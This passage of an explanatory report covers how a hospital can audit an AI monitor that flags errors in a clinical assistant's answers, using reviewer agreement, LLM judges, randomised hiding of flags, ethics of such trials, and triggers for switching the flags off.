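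Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two reviewers each call 5% of answers wrong, they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so 97% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.68. In Seoul, kappa was 0.47 for whether the alert was appropriate and 0.28 for whether the doctor responded appropriately, so judging the response seems to be much harder.

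Even careful reviewers can distort the estimate of missed errors, because those errors are rare. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of the correct answers in the sample of 600 unflagged answers, they will count about 6 correct answers as errors, in addition to the 7 real errors. The estimated sensitivity would then fall from 80% to about 68%.

A second reviewer should therefore check every answer that the first calls wrong, along with a random share of the others, and a third can settle disputes. If a few cases remain doubtful, the hospital should publish the result with and without them. For example, if 3 of the 7 missed errors were debatable, sensitivity would be 80% with them and 87% without.

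### AI judges

A language model can review thousands of answers for the price of a few hours of a physician's time. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a language model at the Mayo Clinic as a judge of 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and discussed any disagreement, bringing in a third physician if necessary. The judge then received the patient's question, the assistant's answer, the relevant medical guidance and the physicians' criteria, which were set out as a series of steps.

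The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.85. It accepted 35 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered wrong (10%) and rejected 50 of the 928 they considered right (5%). It rejected about half of those 50 as incomplete or too vague, so the disagreement was partly due to the judge being stricter than the physicians.

The two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, and the judge counted 372 wrong answers in total. But 28% of the answers in that study were wrong, compared with about 1.2% of the unflagged answers at the example hospital. If the judge made mistakes at the same rates on those unflagged answers, it would find about 273 of the 303 missed errors and wrongly reject 1,382 right answers. A hospital that trusted the judge's verdicts on all 30,000 answers would estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 43% instead of 80%.

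Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. Rearranged for error rates, it is

true error rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

where r is the share of all answers that the judge rejects, f is the share of right answers it rejects, and s is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Here r is 6.4%, f is 5.4% and s is 90.2%, which gives 1.2%. But the Mayo data put f anywhere between 3.9% and 6.8%, and over that range the corrected error rate runs from 2.9% down to below zero. Reviewing 600 answers by hand gives a narrower range, so a judge like this can't replace human reviewers when errors are rare.

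The judge can still help reviewers choose what to review. If it first sorted all 25,950 unflagged answers, reviewers could check 250 that it rejected and 350 that it accepted. They would expect to find about 41 errors in the rejected group, compared with 7 in a random sample of 600 unflagged answers. They would usually find none or one in the accepted group, but they still have to check it because each error found there would represent about 69 among the month's accepted answers.

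The Mayo judge and the assistant used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss some of the same errors. Using a judge from another supplier doesn't remove every bias. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, judges from three model families all preferred replies drafted by GPT-4 to those written by clinicians.

Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on the next. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with six clinicians in evaluating answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria. GPT-5 was generally too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.32. The main attraction of AI judges is their cost,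 which was about $0.12 per answer for the most expensive one, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

*Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, finds that the judges agree with clinicians more about concrete errors than about how much harm an error could do, so people should rate severity. The hospital should also remeasure f and s whenever the answering model changes, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same mistakes with different models.

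### Hiding some flags at random

To measure how much flags help, a hospital has to know what would have happened without them. Comparing the months before and after launch is unreliable, because the models, the staff and the questions change too. In a randomised comparison, the software computes every flag but shows only some, as Wright and colleagues' software did with its alerts.

The simplest audit hides a random share of individual flags. The main outcome is whether the clinician's final decision was wrong, as judged by reviewers who don't know whether the flag was visible. This outcome also includes cases where a clinician abandons a right answer after a false alarm. The hospital should count delays to urgent treatment separately.

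Suppose that, without seeing the flags, doctors at the example hospital catch one wrong answer in five. About 24% of the flagged answers would lead to a wrong decision. If showing the flags reduces this to 18%, a trial would need about 720 flags in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital would collect them in 11 days, but reviewing them would take 144 hours.

This design can't show how flags change the way doctors read unflagged answers, because a doctor who comes to trust those answers will do so whether or not the software hides a particular flag. Doctors can also learn from the flags they see and apply the lesson when a flag is hidden. Randomising small units, such as single flags, makes the groups more alike, but the effects can spill over from one group to the other (Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues, 2020).

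Randomising clinicians avoids most of that spillover, and the hospital can then count wrong decisions across all answers. But the difference is much harder to detect. In the example, wrong decisions would fall from 4.0% to 3.2% of all answers if doctors read unflagged answers as carefully as before, and detecting that fall takes about 8,500 answers in each group. One clinician's decisions also tend to resemble each other, so the trial usually needs to be larger. Multiplying by 1.5, as the AI Consult trial did, brings the total to about 25,500 answers. Reviewing them would take about 2,550 hours, and at 90 answers per clinician the trial would need about 280 clinicians. The hospital can review fewer answers by sampling flagged ones more heavily in both groups, because the software logs the hidden flags too.

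One hospital cannot feasibly measure whether the flags reduce patient harm. If 1 in 100 wrong decisions caused serious harm, a trial would need about 1.8 million answers, or nearly five years of questions at one hospital. Several hospitals could pool their data, but most will have to measure the quality of decisions instead.

Small changes to a warning are easier to test, and nobody has to go without a flag. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, describe quick randomised tests of this kind at NYU Langone Health. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports that, in one test, new wording for a flu vaccine alert made little difference to how often it appeared. The team then removed the button for dismissing the alert and stopped showing it in procedure areas. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and clinicians ordered as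 many vaccinations as before.

### When hiding a flag is unethical

A trial is normally ethical only if experts honestly disagree about which group will do better, a condition called clinical equipoise. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* argues that the condition also applies to trials that randomise clusters of people, such as all the patients of one clinician.

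Most of the example hospital's flags meet this condition. Seven in ten are false, and by the earlier estimate they might do as much harm as good. A flag that is 90% likely to be right about a toxic cefepime dose does not meet it. The hospital should decide in advance, based on score and possible harm, which flags are too serious to hide, and always act on those. The trial's results will then apply only to the other flags.

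The best time to randomise access to the flags is at launch, when no clinician has them yet and the hospital can introduce them ward by ward in a random order. Later, doctors may assume that an answer without a flag has passed a check. Hiding a flag would then mislead them, so the hospital has to tell them that it is hiding some.

Researchers running alert trials often get permission to skip individual consent. One team, quoted in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, argued that its alert only added to normal care, that clinicians could ignore it, and that it was unlikely to do harm. According to *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, researchers in a Michigan trial of alerts about blood thinners notified prescribers by email and let them opt out. An independent board also reviewed adverse events in the 30 days after each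 alert.

Wilson, the first author of the kidney-injury trial, said in The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021) that his team realised early on that it would need such a waiver. After more patients died with alerts than without them at two of the hospitals, he became more cautious about interventions that seem obviously low-risk. "It can be hard to know in the absence of data," he says in *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results*. An independent board should therefore check both groups for harm at fixed points and have the power to stop the trial. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's review board ended the warfarin trial after six months, although no patient had come to harm.

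### How an audit can mislead

Flags can change the record that the hospital later uses to judge them. In Wright and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the alerts recorded 4.6 times as many new diagnoses. If an auditor had counted an alert as correct whenever the diagnosis later appeared on the problem list, the same software would have looked nearly ten times as accurate where clinicians saw its alerts as where they didn't.

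Error flags could change the outcomes used to judge them. If a false alarm leads a doctor to change a correct dose, an audit that compares the AI's answer with the final order will count the flag as correct. An audit that looks for injured patients will count a correct flag as a false alarm if the flag prevented an overdose. Reviewers should instead judge the AI's answer against a reference, using what the doctor knew when asking.

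If the model is updated during an audit, the average over the whole period describes neither version. If the example hospital switches to the better model halfway through the month, flag precision is 30% before the switch and 7% after it, and the pooled figure is 20%. Auditors should keep the results for each version separate.

Changes in the questions can be just as damaging. *The silent trial* describes a model that detected blocked kidneys in infants with an AUROC of 0.90 during development but only 0.50 on new patients. After the researchers corrected for differences in the patients' ages, which kidney was affected and the format of the images, AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. A hospital that opens its system to a new department should draw a separate sample there.

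Reviewers need more answers about small patient groups than a random sample provides. If 5% of questions concern children, a random sample of 600 unflagged answers includes only about 30 on children. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 30, the true error rate could still be about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would have to find no errors in about 300 such answers.

The hospital should also compare clinicians' responses across patient groups, because doctors might act on correct flags more often for some patients than for others. It shouldn't leave this work to an AI judge. In Williams and colleagues' study, the AI judges detected almost no demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, though local clinicians saw some. Four of the five judges also did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

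### When to change or switch off the flags

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after launch, found many calls for rules on retiring a model but little evidence of how hospitals do it. The triggers below are therefore untested. They use the example hospital's monthly samples of 200 flagged and 600 unflagged answers.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| 40 or fewer of the 200 flags are correct | Stop automatic corrections and reconsider the threshold |
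| Reviewers find 14 or more errors in the 600 unflagged answers | Review another 600 and, if the result holds, lower the threshold or restrict the system |
| Doctors abandon more right answers because of flags than they correct wrong ones | Stop the warnings and send the flags to a pharmacist |
| A trial finds more wrong decisions with flags than without | Stop showing the flags |
| A flag delays urgent treatment or contributes to serious harm | Pause that type of flag the same day and investigate |
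| The model changes, or a new department starts using the system | Treat sensitivity and precision as unknown until reviewers have judged a new sample |

If nothing has changed, chance would set off the first trigger about once in 500 months and the second about once in 80. But if the number of missed errors doubled, a single month's sample would fail to reach the second trigger's threshold of 14 almost half the time, so the hospital should also look at running totals over several months.

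The audit plan should set the triggers for switching off the flags before launch and name someone who can do so without waiting for a committee. That person should not be responsible for the monitor's success.

The screen should show when the flags are off, because doctors who are used to them may still assume that an unflagged answer is safe. The monitor can keep running silently so that the hospital has data for deciding whether to turn the flags back on.
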